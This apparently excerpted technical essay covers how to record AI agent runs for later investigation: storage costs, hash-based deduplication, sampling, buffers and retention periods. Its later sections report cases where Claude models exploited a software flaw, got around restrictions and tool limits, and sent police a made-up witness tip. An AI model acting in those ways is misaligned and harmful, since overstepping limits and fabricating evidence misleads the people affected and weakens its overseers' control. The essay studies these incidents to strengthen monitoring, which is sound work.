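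Agents often run for much longer than six steps. Huo and colleagues write that agents fixing problems in software projects often take more than 40 steps, and that the record of a long task can exceed 100,000 tokens. At four bytes per token, a rough average for English text, 100,000 tokens take up only 400 KB.

Exact inputs can take far more space, because each model call receives most of the earlier text again. Suppose an agent makes 100 model calls and each adds 2,000 tokens to the conversation. The first call receives 2,000 tokens, the second 4,000 and the last 200,000. Saving every input whole takes

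2,000 × (1 + 2 + ... + 100) = 2,000 × 5,050 = 10.1 million tokens

or about 40 MB. Saving only the additions takes 100 × 2,000 = 200,000 tokens, or 0.8 MB, which is about 50 times less. For n calls that each add the same amount, the ratio is (n + 1)/2, so longer runs save more.

Compaction reduces the ratio. If the software replaced the first 100,000 tokens with a 2,000-token summary after call 50, the inputs would total 5.3 million tokens, including the call that wrote the summary. Saving every input in full would take about 26 times as much space as saving the additions and the summary.

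A developer can save the additions without losing the exact inputs by storing each piece of text once and referring to it by its hash:

1. When a new piece of text enters the conversation, such as an email or a model's reply, the software calculates its hash. It stores the text under that hash unless the text is already there.
2. For each model call, the software saves a list of the hashes of the pieces in the input, in order.
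3. To recover an input, an investigator looks up each hash on the list and joins the pieces together.

The lists also take up space. If the first list has one hash and each later list adds one, 100 complete lists contain 5,050 hashes of 64 characters each, or 0.32 MB. If each list instead stores only its new hash and a reference to the previous list, all 100 take 13 KB. Instructions and tool descriptions that are the same in every run need to be stored only once.

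Shared storage complicates deletion. Before deleting an email when the record of one run expires, the software has to check whether another run still refers to it. If a person has the right to have that email erased, deleting the single copy removes it from the records of every run, including any under investigation.

### Rebuilding an input the model never received

The lists have to describe what each model call received. If the developer doesn't save them, an investigator might later rebuild the inputs by joining all the additions in order. The rebuilt input for the payment request would then contain the whole email, including the word "unverified", although the model had received only the summary. This is worse than a gap in the record, because it would lead the investigator to blame the payment agent for ignoring a warning that was no longer in its input.

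Truncation, which cuts off text beyond a length limit, causes the same problem. If an email has 3,000 tokens and the software passes on only the first 2,000, the rebuilt input includes 1,000 tokens that the model never received. The software therefore needs to log each compaction and truncation as an event, recording the text before and after the change and the calls it affected.

A developer can also save a hash of each complete input, which takes 6.4 KB for 100 calls. If the rebuilt input has a different hash, something is missing from the record, but the hash doesn't show what. This check can't detect changes the model's provider makes after the text leaves the developer's program, although the provider's token count may reveal a large one.

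### Recording compared with running the model

Storage is cheap compared with the model calls. This rough comparison uses assumed prices of $0.02 per gigabyte per month for storage, $1 per million input tokens for new text, and $0.10 per million for text repeated from the previous call. One 100-call run costs $0.20 for new text and $0.99 for repeated text, or $1.19 before any charge for the model's output. Real prices vary, but the differences below are large enough that exact figures matter little.

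The figures in the table are for a hypothetical company that makes 1,000 such runs a day and keeps the records for 180 days. They include allowances of 60 KB per run for links between values, and 500 MB for a separate copy of the mailbox and register.

| Record | One run | 180,000 runs | Storage cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run record | 0.5 KB | 90 MB | Less than $0.01 |
| Call record | 0.8 MB | 144 GB | $2.88 |
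| Full-input record, each piece stored once | 0.81 MB | 146 GB | $2.93 |
| Full-input record, every input saved whole | 40.4 MB | 7.3 TB | $145 |
| Value record, each piece stored once | 0.87 MB | 157 GB | $3.14 |
| Replayable record, separate copies for each run | 501 MB | 90 TB | $1,800 |

The model calls would cost about $35,700 a month. Moving from a call record to a full-input record would add about five cents to the monthly storage bill, because the call record already contains most of the input text. A service that makes the text searchable would probably charge more than plain storage, but even at 100 times the price, the full-input record would cost less than 1% as much as the model calls.

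The replayable record is the exception, and most of its cost comes from copying the same mailbox and register 1,000 times a day. Copying them once a day would cut the monthly cost of those copies from $1,800 to $1.80. The company would then have to log every change made during the day, so that an investigator could restore the data as it was when the agent read it.

Recording also slows the run. In this example the software writes about 8 KB for each model call, which should hardly delay a call that takes several seconds. Lipstick slowed the dealership workflow so much because it recorded every operation on every table row, whereas a call log needs only a few entries per call. The delay may be more noticeable if the payment tool must wait for a separate server to confirm each log entry. Souza and colleagues' wrapper can log the response time of each model call, which would help a developer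 compare runs with and without recording.

Huo and colleagues nevertheless say that storing, indexing and retrieving these records well enough for debugging is a research problem. Much of the difficulty is finding the relevant part, because most of a long record has nothing to do with any given failure. They say the main way to handle this is memory distillation, which turns past runs into short, reusable lessons that may improve the agent's later work. But a company that kept only the lessons would be compacting its evidence and could again lose a word like "unverified".

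Another way to shorten a record is to keep only the evidence for each decision. For the payment, this might be a note that the account number came from email 5531. Wang and colleagues point out that different runs can have the same evidence links, so those links alone can't show how an agent ran. The note would be the same whether or not the checking agent had received the warning.

### Keeping one run in a hundred

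A company could also keep full records of a random 1% of runs. Any particular harmful run then has a 1% chance of being in the sample. If the same fault causes harm in k separate runs, the chance of keeping at least one of them is

1 − 0.99^k

which is about 10% for ten harmful runs and reaches 50% only at 69. That might be enough to diagnose a common fault eventually, but it is little use to the supplier whose payment went missing.

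Random samples are much better for measuring how often something happens. A 1% sample of 100,000 runs keeps about 1,000. If the summaries in 75% of those dropped a warning, the rate across all runs would probably be within three percentage points of that. The company could discover that its compaction prompt was faulty without having the record of any payment that went wrong.

The sampling has to cover whole runs. If the paying agent and the checking agent decided independently whether to keep their parts, the company would have both parts of only one run in 10,000. The first agent therefore has to decide whether to keep the run and pass that decision on.

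The company can also wait until each run ends and keep its record only if the run looks unusual. This preserves runs with errors or refusals, but it would have missed the wrong payment, which ended with an approval and a successful transfer. A rule to keep the record of every first payment to a new account would have preserved it. Such rules are probably worth having, but each covers only a danger someone has already thought of.

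### Recording in full before irreversible actions

Payments are hard to reverse, so a developer might start full recording only when an agent requests one. In the payment run, recording would then start at step 4, after the summary had lost the word at step 3. The record would show the failed check, including what the checking agent received, but would contain no evidence of why the warning was missing from the request.

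A buffer solves part of this problem by temporarily holding the full record of every run. The software saves the record permanently if the agent requests a payment and otherwise deletes it when the run ends. A buffer that holds only the last 20 steps would lose the step where the agent opened the email if that happened 60 steps before the payment. There is little reason to make the buffer that short, since 1,000 simultaneous runs of 0.8 MB each take up 0.8 GB.

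Even a buffer for the whole run misses causes from earlier runs. If the agent had saved the fraudulent account number in a memory note last week, the run that wrote the note might not have included a payment, so the software would have deleted that run's record. The developer could label each note with the run that wrote it and keep that run's record for as long as any agent can use the note.

It is also hard to list in advance which actions should trigger recording. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of action that Claude models should not have taken:

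- running commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
- using link-shortening services to get around limits in a tool for fetching web pages.

A trigger for payments would have caught none of these cases. Some could look like ordinary reading in a log that kept only tool names, because the agent fetches a page whether or not it uses a shortened link to avoid a limit. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the cyber incidents it reported in July and September.

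The form case shows that a sensible list of prohibited actions can be incomplete. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page concerned an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

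If Anthropic had used the same list of forbidden actions to trigger full recording, the tip might not have triggered it. A broader trigger, such as any request that sends text to an outside website, would have worked here. But it would also have recorded a large share of all runs, and recording every run would have been simpler.

The tip also shows what each level adds in a real case. A run record might show only that the model completed a task on a web page. A call record with the page's text and the submitted form would show that the model had invented its sighting. An investigator would need the full input to find out that the instructions hadn't ruled out submitting forms.

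### Deleting records before anyone notices

The model submitted the tip on 18 July. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days later. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the submission, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*.

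If Anthropic had deleted its logs after 30 days, the transcript would have been gone by 17 August. With a 60-day limit, it would have been gone by 16 September, still before anyone had found the tip. If Anthropic had kept only a random 1% of its test runs, it would have had a 99% chance of losing the transcript immediately.

Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, and that the police found their copy in the website's records only after Anthropic contacted them. Without Anthropic's log, probably nobody would have connected the tip to an AI model. If the website had forwarded it, detectives might have spent time looking for a witness who didn't exist.

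Keeping the log made the discovery possible but did not make it quick. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Most of the delay came before Anthropic found the tip, and another nine days passed before it told the police. Keeping the log for longer would not have shortened either period. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

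A retention period should therefore depend on how long harm usually takes to surface, with some allowance for slower cases. Ninety days would have been just long enough for the tip but far too short for Anthropic's fourth cyber incident. An agent's wrong entry in a tax record could go unnoticed until an audit years later.

Searching an archive can cost much more than keeping it. When Anthropic widened its search for cyber incidents, the first scan left about 2% of the transcripts for Claude to review. At the prices assumed above, having a model read a token once costs as much as storing it for 12,500 months. If the transcripts in that 2% were of average length, reading them would cost as much as storing the whole archive for about 20 years.

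Shortening the retention period to cut storage costs therefore saves a company very little. It can save more by making the records easy to search without a model. If the call record has separate fields for the type of action and the website that received it, an ordinary database query can list every form an agent submitted to an outside site. For test runs on random web pages, this list might be short enough for someone to check every day.
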